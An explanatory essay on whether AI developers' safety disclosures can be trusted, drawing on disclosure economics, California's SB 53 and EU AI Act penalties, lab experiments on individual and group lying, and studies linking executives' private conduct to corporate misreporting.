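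We can't infer from a laboratory game with small payments how a regulator reads a risk report. But the kind of feedback that helped these receivers is scarce for readers of AI safety documents, who may wait years to learn what a developer left out, or never learn it. Professional evaluators should do better than the general public, since they know which results a system card normally includes and notice when one is missing.

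### When telling the truth helps a rival

In a 1983 model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, disclosure also has a fixed cost, for instance because competitors use what they learn. Suppose developers' scores are evenly spread between 0 and 100, and publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points. Developers that score below 20 then stay silent. Their scores average 10, so outsiders value a silent developer at 10, which is also what a developer with a 20 is left with if it publishes and pays the cost. If publishing costs 30 points, the cut-off rises to 60. Two equally selfish companies can therefore seem very different in candour because one has more trade secrets to protect.

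*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI. A developer finds checkable evidence that its model is dangerous and decides whether to warn the public. A warning lets others protect themselves, for example by patching vulnerable software. But advanced developers are more likely to find such dangers, so a rival takes the warning as a sign that the developer is ahead and may speed up its own research. Advanced developers lose more when a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often.

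Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of developers with such evidence are advanced, and that a rival gains from speeding up only if the developer issuing the warning is more than 50% likely to be advanced. A developer gains 3.5 from warning, but if the rival speeds up, an advanced developer loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1. Preparing the warning also reduces the developer's gain by an amount equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Under Ding's equations, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. A less advanced developer therefore expects to gain 3.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 3 before subtracting the preparation amount, so it warns in the 30% of cases where that amount is below 3. An advanced developer expects to gain only 2 and warns in 20% of cases. Exactly half of the warnings come from advanced developers, since 0.6 × 20% equals 0.4 × 30%, so the rival has no reason to change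 what it does.

All the developers in this example have the same morals, but an observer who counted warnings would find the less advanced ones considerably more candid and might well credit the people who run them. To compare character fairly, the observer would have to compare companies with similar leads to protect, and outsiders often don't know how large those leads are.

If a government rewards candour by raising the benefit of warning from 3.5 to 5.25, the warning rates rise to 45% and 30%, but as a side effect the rival now speeds up after three quarters of warnings. Ding also finds that a confidential channel to a narrower audience can reduce how often public warnings prompt a rival to speed up. In the special case where a developer's only reason to warn is to reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings make an accident less likely overall, even with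 the rival's response included.

### Statements nobody can check

The models so far assume that firms don't lie. Grossman says they don't apply to a doctor who announces "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because patients have no easy way to verify it. Many statements about AI safety are closer to the doctor's claim than to a count of apples, which is easy to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement that outside testers found no added danger from weapons of mass destruction above some threshold. To evaluate it, a reader would need the test procedure and the reasons for the threshold, which developers almost never publish. The same paper cites a 2025 index that gave developers an average transparency score of 40 out of 100.

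Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it brings the speaker no direct loss and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such statements can convey. Suppose only the developer knows how dangerous a model is, on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator wants to set restrictions at exactly that level, and the developer always wants them 10 points lower. The developer can't credibly report the exact danger, because if the regulator believed whatever figure it gave, it would report one 10 points too low.

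A vaguer report can still be credible. Say the developer reports "low" if the danger is below 70 and "high" if it is above. The regulator then sets restrictions at the average danger in the reported range, 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A developer whose model has a danger of exactly 70 would like restrictions of 60, which is 25 away from either response, so it doesn't mind which report it makes. It prefers to say "low" if the danger is lower than 70 and "high" if it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. But if the developer wants restrictions at least 25 points lower than the regulator does, nothing it says conveys any information.

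This model assumes that nobody minds lying, so a leader's character matters only if it affects what the leader wants. A leader who cares about the public may want nearly the same restrictions as the regulator, and can then tell the regulator quite a lot and be believed. Investor pressure can move the leader's aims away from the regulator's again without making the leader a less truthful person.

#### When lying has a cost

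Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) models people who are worse off when they lie, either because they dislike lying or because they may face a penalty. In a simple version, a developer gains *s* for each extra point of apparent safety and loses *k·x*²/2 for exaggerating by *x* points, so the loss grows faster than the size of the lie. The developer exaggerates until the loss from one more point equals the gain, which happens when *x* = *s*/*k*. With *s* = 10 and *k* = 2, it exaggerates by five points over most of the scale. Near the top it runs out of room to exaggerate, and the safest developers all make the same claim.

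Readers who understand that the developer adds five points to its score subtract them and are not deceived. But the developer can't stop adding them, because if it reports a true score of 60, readers will conclude that the score is 55.

Personal character enters the model through *k*. A leader who dislikes lying twice as much exaggerates half as much, but if the stake also doubles, the exaggeration returns to its original level. The stake can easily grow faster than a person's reluctance to lie, and only someone who wouldn't lie for any amount of money is unaffected. For example, a chief executive might own 1% of the company and be willing to give up $5 million to avoid telling a particular lie. If the lie adds $1 billion to the company's value, the executive's share is $10 million, which outweighs that reluctance.

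Knowing a leader's character is more useful when statements can't be verified than when they can. If readers subtract five points from every report, they will underrate a developer that exaggerates by one and overrate a developer that exaggerates by nine. They could correct this if they knew both how much each leader minded lying and who else had worked on the report.

#### Reputation and the value of being believed later

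People also tell the truth because they want others to believe them next time. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, discuss reputation as a way of getting firms to keep their promises without an outside enforcer. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a developer each time it publishes a risk report, and that each report has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Its future credibility is then worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + ... = 90. If outsiders are certain to catch a lie and never believe the developer again, lying benefits the developer only if it gains more than 90. If they catch only half of lies, it needs to gain only more than 45.

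A developer has less reason to be honest when it is less likely to report again. If the chance of another report falls from 90% to 50%, future credibility is worth only 10. This could be a problem in AI, where some leaders expect a short period of competition to decide which company comes out ahead. They may value the next year's sales and funding more than trust five years later.

Reputation also depends on someone reporting what developers do. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models a market in which developers choose whether to pay extra to make a product safe, the media monitor those choices and report them to users, and users decide whether to adopt the product. Even selfish developers have a reason to make their products safe in this market, as long as the reports are accurate and users act on them. Journalists who can see only a company's public statements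 would struggle to report its safety choices accurately.

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) adds the adviser's character to the problem. A listener doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend, who shares the listener's interests, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy may tell the truth for a long time to build up trust, and then lie when there is enough to gain. A record of truthful statements about small matters is therefore weak evidence that an adviser will be truthful about a large one. Suppose an observer is 80% confident that a developer is a friend, and that an enemy would tell the truth about nine out of ten small matters. Ten truthful statements raise that confidence to 92%. If an enemy would always tell the truth about small matters, the statements don't raise it at all.

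#### What makes a signal costly

A trustworthy company may try to distinguish itself by doing something that an untrustworthy one wouldn't. The economist Michael Spence made this idea famous in 1973 with a model of education. In the model, talented workers find studying easier and so study more, which lets employers recognise them even if the studying teaches them nothing useful. Such an act is called a costly signal. It must cost an untrustworthy company more than a trustworthy one, and enough that the untrustworthy company would lose more than it gained by imitating it.

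Suppose public trust is worth 10 to any developer. Letting outside evaluators publish whatever they find costs an honest developer 4 in fees and delays. A developer with something to hide pays the same 4 and can also expect to lose 20 through exposure, so only the honest one gains by inviting the evaluators. An advertising campaign about responsibility, however expensive, would cost both the same and so wouldn't distinguish them. If trust were worth 30, the invitation wouldn't distinguish them either, because the dishonest developer would also gain from it at an expected cost of 24.

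Grossman considers warranties for products whose quality is hard to verify but whose breakdowns are easy to see. If the seller offers less than a full warranty, buyers conclude that the product is poor. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for accidents its models cause. This might work for moderate damage, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it has. A warranty it could never honour costs a reckless developer no more than a careful one, so offering it wouldn't show buyers which kind of developer they were dealing with.

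### What AI developers stand to gain and lose

In late 2026, frontier developers have strong reasons to conceal some of what they know. Ding suggests that Anthropic may have helped a rival in April when it warned that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders learned that they needed to act, but competitors also learned what Anthropic had built. Ding says public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. But OpenAI reported that it started work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, so it does respond to signs of progress.

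Disclosures about internal work can have the same effect. Charnock and colleagues point out that if a developer reveals that it has shifted a lot of computing power to its own research, competitors may feel they have to do the same. Revealing that models work with little human oversight could also attract regulators' attention. An injured person's lawyer would look for documents showing that staff knew of a danger before release, so the risk of liability gives a company a reason to write less down as well as to publish less.

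The need to raise money can push an AI developer either to conceal a model's dangers or to disclose them. Training frontier models takes enormous amounts of money, and investors are unlikely to welcome news that a model may be too dangerous to sell. But a dangerous model is also an impressive one, and OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Whether or not that was fair, an alarming disclosure isn't automatically a costly signal of honesty. It is better evidence of honesty when the danger reflects badly on the company, as with a failure of its own monitoring, than when it mainly shows how capable the model is.

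Developers also have reasons to be candid. They compete for researchers, some of whom care strongly about safety and will see the internal test results once hired. A company that misleads the public about those results risks losing these researchers. Business customers come back every year and can compare a developer's claims with their own experience, though they can more easily notice that a model is unreliable at accounting than that it would help someone make a weapon. Charnock and colleagues add that disclosures build trust partly because they create a record that others can use to check later claims.

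In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public has to file a registration statement, and investors can sue over material misstatements or misleading omissions in it. The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors sign it and can be personally liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. This gives even an unscrupulous executive a reason to have the text checked. Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research appeared in such a filing. But securities law protects investors, so a danger that would fall mostly on other people may not seem material to the share price until it leads to lawsuits or regulation.

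### What the law requires and what a false statement costs

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, assesses models against them, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification, which should make revisions easier to notice.

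When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

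In terms of Dye's model, these rules raise the probability that a result exists and give outsiders reason to expect one, so silence becomes more suspicious. But the developer writes the framework that determines which assessments it must carry out. Large developers also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, but these are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments. A confidential report is less likely to spur on a rival, but outsiders have to rely on the state to read it critically.

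The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about how a large developer is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The same amendments cut this maximum from $10 million. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law also forbids smaller frontier developers to mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep its promises but also to make them vague.

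The European Union relies more on reports to the regulator. Developers can sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. Charnock and colleagues quote a clause requiring each report to describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop and evaluate other models. Signatories need only publish summaries of these documents, and only so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. They may leave out sensitive commercial information.

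Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer under Article 101 of the AI Act for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A misleading blog post or interview wouldn't by itself trigger this fine, because it isn't addressed to the Commission. California's maximum is far smaller, but its ban covers what developers tell the public.

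A rough calculation compares these penalties with the other deterrents to lying. Suppose a false statement would gain a company *G*, and its leader's reluctance to lie is equivalent to a loss of *c*. Outsiders discover the lie with probability *q*, in which case the company loses *R* through lost trust and *F* in fines. Lying is worthwhile if *G* > *c* + *q*(*R* + *F*). With California's $1 million fine for *F*, and invented values of $20 million for *c*, 30% for *q* and $1 billion for *R*, the gain has to exceed about $320 million. A $300 million fine would raise this threshold to $410 million. Doubling the leader's reluctance instead would raise it to about $340 million, and doubling the chance of discovery would raise it to about $620 million.

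In this example, the character of the staff may matter more than that of the chief executive, because employees who are willing to speak up make discovery more likely. If discovery were less likely or would damage trust less, the leader's reluctance to lie would make up more of the total deterrent. A leader who absolutely refused to lie would stop the statement whatever the gain, unless the board or the investors replaced them with someone willing to make it.

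## Experiments on honesty in individuals, professions and groups

The argument that a company with honest leaders will itself be honest depends partly on whether people who are honest in general stay honest at work. Psychologists and economists have studied this by giving people a chance to lie or cheat, often for money and with apparently no one watching. They have varied the situation, reminded people of their jobs, and had them act in pairs or groups.

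### Does honesty carry over between situations?

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than 8,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. They let pupils mark their own tests after secretly recording the original answers. They asked pupils to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which hardly anyone can do well without peeking. Pupils also reported their own scores in athletic contests and worked on puzzles containing coins they could steal.

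*Studies in Deceit* (1928) found that a child who cheated on one type of test was only slightly more likely to cheat on another. The average correlation was about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Children were much more consistent when they repeated the same type of test.

Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, explains that with a correlation of 0.23, a person who behaves more honestly than another in one situation has a less than 60% chance of doing so in the next, compared with 50% by guessing. People asked to estimate this chance typically put it at about 80%. Someone who has seen an executive be scrupulous about a private debt is therefore likely to be overconfident that the executive's next statement to a regulator will be honest.

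Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, used such findings to argue for situationism, the view that behaviour depends more on circumstances, and less on character, than people suppose. Croom (2014), in *Vindicating virtue*, lists Hartshorne and May's research among four studies on which situationists have relied heavily. Situationists argue that if most people had traits like honesty or compassion in the traditional sense, careful observation would find them acting accordingly in very different situations. Because it doesn't, they conclude that most people lack such traits.

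Their best-known example is a 1972 experiment on helpfulness. Of the 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth, 14 helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, but only one of the 25 who hadn't found a dime did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes that this study had replication problems, although many other studies found that mood affects helping.

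Some critics reply that virtue has always been rare, so it is unsurprising to find that most people lack it. This may be a sound defence of Aristotle's ethics, but an outsider would still need a way to recognise the few executives who are honest everywhere. Others say that people in the experiments had good reasons to behave differently in different situations. A hurried passer-by who doesn't stop to help may be keeping a promise to someone else. This explanation is harder to apply to a child who copies answers in class but reports athletic scores truthfully.

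The two sides have moved closer together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, all mainstream participants accept that behaviour depends on both the person and the situation, and Harman has since written that social psychology doesn't disprove the existence of character traits. Doris always allowed for "local" traits, which show up reliably only in a narrow range of circumstances. If honesty is local, an executive's past statements to regulators should be an outsider's best evidence about the next one.

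#### Averages are easier to predict than single acts

The psychologist Seymour Epstein defended the idea that traits predict behaviour by pointing out that researchers had been trying to predict single acts. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* compares single acts to measurements with a metre stick, which are sometimes a little too long and sometimes a little too short. These errors tend to cancel out over many measurements, as the effects of particular situations do over many acts.

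Averaging over several tests makes a child's honesty easier to predict. If any two tests correlate at 0.23, Hartshorne and May's figure, a standard formula implies that a child's average over nine tests correlates at about 0.73 with the child's average over nine others. Someone who knew both children's averages on the first nine tests would correctly predict which of the two would behave more honestly over the next nine about 76% of the time.

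But a child's average over nine tests correlates at only about 0.41 with their result on one further test. Even an average over unlimited tests would reach only 0.48 (the square root of 0.23), and would rank two children in the wrong order on the next test about one time in three. Doris points out that Epstein himself called predicting particular acts in particular situations "usually hopeless".

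A long record of someone's behaviour can be a good guide to how honest they generally are but a poor guide to whether they will mislead people on one important occasion. Institutional honesty is also a general tendency, which makes it more plausible that character could predict it. But a government deciding whether to rely on a particular risk report has to judge honesty on a single occasion, which is harder.

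Doris also objects that consistently good behaviour proves little if none of the situations put pressure on the person, much as truthfulness about small matters proves little in Sobel's model of credibility.

### Measuring lies without catching liars

In most recent experiments, people toss a coin or roll a die in private and earn money by reporting a particular result. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can estimate how many did because they know how often the winning result should come up.

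In one of these studies, 88 people rolled a die and received €5 if they said that it had shown a particular number. About 15 of them should have rolled that number, but 40 said they had, so about 25 of the 40 claims were probably false. The other 73 or so had a chance to lie, and about 35% of them took it. More generally, if *p* is the chance of winning honestly and *d* is the share of people prepared to lie, the share who claim the prize is

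*d* + (1 − *d*)*p*

Researchers know *p* and observe the total, so they can solve for *d*. They can then test whether *d* is higher in one group than in another, or among people with a particular personality.

In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) combined the raw data from 16 studies, with 5,002 responses in total. They estimated that 26% of people were willing to lie, although the figure varied a good deal between studies. The best predictor was honesty-humility, a personality trait measured with questions about sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait had roughly half the odds of lying (an odds ratio of 0.53).

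People who scored one standard deviation below average on honesty-humility had an estimated 38% chance of lying, compared with 15% for people one standard deviation above average. At two standard deviations, the figures were 54% and 9%. None of the other basic personality traits improved the prediction much beyond honesty-humility.

This supports judging people by character more than Hartshorne and May's results do. Suppose half of a group of executives score one standard deviation above average and half score one below, and that they lie at the estimated rates. A high score would then be about twice as common among truth-tellers as among liars (a likelihood ratio of about 2.1). That's useful, but 15% of the high scorers would still lie, and most of the low scorers would tell the truth.

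The questionnaire partly asks about dishonesty, for instance whether people would steal a million dollars if they were sure to get away with it. The link between their answers and lying in the task was no weaker in studies that left at least two weeks between the two, which suggests that people don't lie in the task just to be consistent with their answers. *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2024), which measured the dishonesty of 1,916 people twice, about five weeks apart, again describes honesty-humility as a robust predictor.

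A more serious problem is that outside observers don't have these scores. The participants had little to gain by making themselves look good on the questionnaire, but an AI executive would have much to gain if regulators were going to read the answers. Observers usually have to rely on interviews and other people's opinions, which probably predict lying less well than a frankly answered questionnaire.

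### Bankers reminded of their jobs

In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested whether people become less honest when they think of themselves as employees. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and randomly assigned them to answer questions about either their work, such as how long they had been in banking, or their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and could earn $20 for each winning toss they reported.

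The employees who had been thinking about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is close enough to half to be luck. Those who had been thinking about the bank reported winning 58.2%. If all the wins above half were lies, the second group misreported about 16% of their losing tosses.

Because the questions were assigned at random, the two groups should have had a similar mix of honest and dishonest people. Someone who judged these employees by the leisure group's behaviour would have correctly concluded that they were honest on average, but would have been wrong about how they behaved a few minutes after thinking about work.

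The researchers attributed the difference to the bank's business culture, meaning its unwritten norms. They also tested 80 people from other banks, whose results didn't differ statistically from those at the first bank. Questions about work did not make a further 133 people from other industries less honest. In a summary published by the University of Zurich (2014), the researchers warned against concluding that bankers are generally dishonest, or even generally dishonest at work, since some participants probably lied and others didn't.

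#### A replication that few banks would join

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), repeated the task with 1,282 people in five populations, including 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. The bankers lied to some extent, but those who had been thinking about work didn't lie significantly more than the others. Thinking about work also had no significant effect on people in other professions.

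Chance is unlikely to explain the result at the larger bank. If its 620 employees were split evenly between the two groups and tossed ten times each, a gap as large as the original 6.6 percentage points would be about five times the typical error from chance. In the original sample of 128, the gap was only about 2.4 times the typical error for a sample of that size. Both multiples would be somewhat lower after allowing for some people lying on many tosses and others on none. So either the original finding was partly luck, or the banks really differed.

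There is good reason to think the banks that took part differed from those that declined. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that Rahwan and her co-authors approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and that only two, both commercial banks, agreed to take part. Many of the institutions worried about what the study might find. The researchers expected that only banks with a sound culture had joined.

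Cohn and his co-authors agreed, and argued in a reply that selective participation can undermine attempts to replicate such work. Ritter (2019), in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, reports that they pointed out that the original bank had been involved in several prominent legal disputes over its business practices. It also did trading and investment banking, unlike the commercial banks in the replication. They added that they had never meant to suggest that all banks had a bad culture.

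Their reply is persuasive about the replication, but it makes the original claim hard to test. If only banks with a good culture let researchers in, a null result is weak evidence about other banks. The evidence is one positive result from a bank with a troubled record and two null results from banks that were willing to be studied. These results are consistent with the effect of work on honesty varying between employers, but they don't establish it.

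Selective participation would also be a problem if the experiment were repeated at AI developers. A developer that suspected its staff would do badly could decline, as 25 financial institutions did, and say that its researchers were busy. Refusing would be weak evidence against a developer, because one with honest staff might really be busy or might distrust coin-toss studies.

### What changes when people lie together

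Several people usually produce a company's statements, so experiments on groups are more relevant to the question than those on individuals. In a task that Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi devised in 2015, one person privately rolls a die and reports the number to a partner, who then rolls another die and also reports a number. If the reports match, each person receives that number of euros. Otherwise, neither receives anything. Honest pairs would match one time in six, but pairs in the original study reported matches in about four fifths of rounds when both partners had the same financial interest.

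In this task, the first person can raise the amount at stake by falsely reporting a six, and the second can secure the money by falsely reporting a match. Either can also report honestly and still profit from the other's lie, which researchers call ethical free riding. Similarly, a company executive who never exaggerates may benefit from a colleague who does.

Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig (2018) studied how group discussion affects lying. Three people saw the same die roll on their screens, chatted online, and then each reported a number. If all three numbers matched, the group earned money according to that number. The researchers knew the actual roll, so they could identify each lie, unlike in the private tasks. Roughly 60% of people lied when they decided alone, compared with nearly 90% after a group discussion. Lying rose even when members' pay didn't depend on agreeing,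 so the need to coordinate can't fully explain the increase. People seem to have learned from the chat that others considered lying acceptable.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 versions of such experiments, with 10,923 participants and 87,771 decisions. On a common scale from 0% for honest reports to 100% for the largest lies the task allowed, the average was 35.6%. Groups therefore lied a good deal but left most of the possible profit unclaimed. A purely selfish group would have claimed more, since nobody faced a penalty for lying.

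The average of 35.6% covers results that range from almost 0% in some versions to 96% in others. The blog Data Colada has argued, about a similar analysis of individual dishonesty, that even studies in which people privately flip a coin are too different to combine. The average is therefore best read as a description of these experiments, not as an estimate of how dishonest groups are in general.

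#### Partners become alike

Comparisons between people doing the same task are more informative. In repeated versions of the two-person die game where partners' interests were aligned, the second person reported a match 52% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from honest reporting. Pairs reported double sixes, the most profitable result, in 28% of rounds, about ten times as often as honest pairs would.

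Leib and colleagues counted someone as a brazen liar if they reported the most profitable result in every round. Among people whose partner went first and always reported a six, 68% were brazen liars themselves, compared with 26% of the rest. Experimenters assigned partners in these games, so the similarity probably comes mostly from people influencing each other rather than from liars seeking each other out. Pairs also lied more as the game went on.

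Estimating a group's honesty by adding up what is known about its members can miss how they affect each other. About 18% of those who went first and 33% of those who went second were brazen. If partners hadn't affected each other, both would have been brazen in about 6% of pairs (0.18 × 0.33), but both were in about 12%. An outsider who treated each member of a drafting team as an independent safeguard could similarly underestimate how often all of them go along with a misleading sentence.

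Character still made a difference in groups. In one of the studies in the analysis, Jörg Gross and Carsten De Dreu sorted people by whether they tended to follow or break rules, then paired similar people. Pairs of rule followers scored 16% on the dishonesty scale, and pairs of rule breakers scored 41%. This gap is about as large as the one between people with high and low honesty-humility scores when they act alone, although the two scales measure different things. So hiring honest people may well make a team more honest, if enough of them work on the same document.

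If dishonesty spreads between colleagues, stopping it early should do more good than punishing it later. Leib, writing for general readers, suggests that managers shouldn't tolerate even small deceptions, and should forgive whistleblowers for their own part in wrongdoing. These suggestions conflict somewhat, because an employee who expects no tolerance for a small lie has a reason to hide it until it becomes a large one.

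### From die rolls to risk reports

The participants in these experiments were mostly young (26 on average in the group studies that recorded age) and usually strangers. They could rarely gain more than a few dozen dollars, and the group studies excluded any task that punished lying. By contrast, an executive who approves a false statement about a dangerous model could gain or lose millions, faces scrutiny from lawyers and journalists, and will have to work with the same colleagues next year.

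Some of these differences suggest that the experiments exaggerate how readily people would deceive the public. Groups scored 46.5% on the dishonesty scale in laboratories but 12.7% in the field. Most of the field studies used laboratory tasks in other settings, although one observed whether restaurant diners kept excess change. Groups also lied less when someone other than the experimenter would bear the loss, by about 17 percentage points after allowing for other differences between studies. However, an executive might be less reluctant to mislead the public about a model's dangers than to take money from a charity, because the harm, though it could affect a great many people, is uncertain and those people are distant.

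Evidence on whether larger stakes increase dishonesty is mixed. Heck and colleagues cite studies in which the share of individuals prepared to lie stayed about the same when the prize rose substantially. In group tasks where people reported one after another, each extra dollar at stake was associated with an increase of 1.3 percentage points on the dishonesty scale, but the other group tasks showed no such pattern. Results from prizes of up to $50 can't be extrapolated to a stake in an AI company. Research on executives who misreported their companies' accounts is better evidence of how people behave when that much money is at stake.

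The experiments also mostly leave out misleading statements that are literally true. People who would never report a false die roll may be comfortable choosing favourable tests or wording, especially if several colleagues have already approved the choice. Leib and colleagues' results suggest that people lie more when they can still think of themselves as honest, and a carefully worded system card makes that easier than a die roll does.

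These tasks therefore can't show how often AI developers mislead the public, or how much an honest chief executive would lower that rate. They do offer an outsider some reason to give more weight to how an executive behaved under pressure in a similar job than to how the executive treats friends.

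## Statistical studies of executives' conduct and corporate misreporting

Public companies publish accounts every year, and some of those accounts later turn out to be false. This gives researchers a long record of misleading statements by companies whose executives had a lot of money at stake. Economists and accounting researchers have compared this record with information about those executives, including their extramarital affairs, their traffic offences and how they arranged their own pay. Most research on wrongdoing by chief executives measures financial misstatements, according to *CEO Wrongdoing*, a review by Schnatterly, Gangloff and Tuschke (2018). The research is therefore most informative about whether a leader's conduct predicts a company's honesty about money.

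### Executives on an infidelity website

In 2015 hackers released customer records from Ashley Madison, a website for married people looking for an affair. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings*, searched these records for top executives of US public companies. To avoid false matches, they counted only paying users, whose names and billing addresses they could compare with the executives' own. Among executives who served between 2008 and 2014, they found that 47 of 2,654 chief executives and 48 of 2,797 chief financial officers were paying users.

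The main analysis covered 7,899 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year). A firm-year counted as an infraction if the company later restated its accounts for that year or faced a shareholder class action over it, and 5.6% did. If the chief executive or finance chief was a user, the probability of an infraction was 5.6 percentage points higher, or roughly double the risk, after allowing for the executives' age and sex and the company's size, profitability and debt. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few users, and the true increase could plausibly be from about 2 to 9 points.

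The same pattern appeared in three other groups.

| People accused of misconduct | Paying users among them | Paying users in a comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| People sued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 4.1% | 2.3% |

Deceiving a spouse and misleading investors are quite different acts, so a correlation between them is evidence against the more extreme forms of situationism. But past misconduct in the same job predicted misconduct better than infidelity did, which fits Doris's idea of local traits. Financial advisers who used the site had about twice the odds of misconduct, while earlier research found that advisers with past offences were about five times as likely as others to offend.

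Griffin and colleagues also checked 15,360 other top executives and found 159 paying users, but these executives' use of the site had no relation to company infractions. If a dishonest company culture had attracted unfaithful people, one would expect to find more of them throughout senior management. The result suggests that an outsider learns more from the conduct of the chief executive and finance chief, who have most control over the accounts, than from that of the leadership group as a whole. At an AI developer, the heads of research and safety might have most control over a system card, so their conduct may also be informative.

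### What a doubled risk tells an observer

Suppose an observer distrusts every company whose CEO or CFO used the site. About 1.7% of CEOs and CFOs did, so assume the observer flags 2% of firm-years. The study's figures then imply roughly the following for 10,000 firm-years.

| | Detected infraction | No detected infraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 178 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 538 | 9,262 | 9,800 |
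| Total | 560 | 9,440 | 10,000 |

About 89% of the flagged firm-years have no detected infraction. The flagged firm-years contain only about 4% of all infractions, so the observer would miss 538 of the 560.

A flag is still some evidence of misconduct, since it is about 2.1 times as common among firm-years with an infraction as among the rest. If the same ratio applied to an AI developer that an observer was 80% sure was honest, learning that its chief executive was a user would lower this confidence to about 66%, while learning that the chief executive wasn't a user would raise it only to 80.3%. The absence of a flag should barely change the observer's confidence because most infractions happen at companies whose leaders aren't flagged.

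The study's low pseudo-R² also shows how little its results help with prediction. Pseudo-R² measures how much better a statistical model fits the data than assuming the average risk for every company, with 0 meaning no improvement and values close to 1 meaning nearly perfect prediction. The main model's value was 0.023, even though it included the company's finances as well as use of the site. In a version that also counted users in the local county, adding the state and industry raised the value from 0.026 to 0.085. Some of that increase comes from having more variables, but a company's location and industry seem to have helped prediction more than its executives' private lives.

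Use of one website is also a poor measure of infidelity. Griffin and colleagues cite research suggesting that 20% to 40% of men and 20% to 25% of women have an affair at some point, so most unfaithful executives were probably in the comparison group. A better measure would flag many more companies, and nobody knows whether those companies would also have double the risk.

### Dishonest leaders and careless ones

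A company may misreport because its leader is dishonest, or because the leader runs it in a way that lets other people misreport. In *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, a working paper for an article published in 2015, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2012) tried to separate these two routes, which they call the propensity channel and the culture channel. They use "culture" mainly to mean the company's controls, such as its accounting checks, how closely the board monitors management, and the incentives in executives' pay.

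"Executives' 'Off-the-Job' Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk" matched each of 109 companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud, in cases that began between 1992 and 2004, with a similar company not accused of fraud. Private investigators searched for the chief executives' luxury possessions and legal records, which ranged from speeding tickets to domestic violence.

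#### Leaders with legal records

About 20% of the chief executives at the fraud companies had a legal record, compared with 4.5% at the others. Twelve chief executives at the fraud companies, and none at the others, had committed serious offences such as drink-driving or domestic violence. In the matched sample, a company whose chief executive had a record was a little over twice as likely to begin a fraud in the next year, and the SEC was about seven times as likely to name that chief executive as a perpetrator.

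However, the SEC was no more likely to name other insiders at these companies, and unintentional accounting errors were no more common. Davidson and colleagues therefore found no sign that leaders with records ran companies with weaker controls. The risk from these leaders seems to have come mainly from their own actions.

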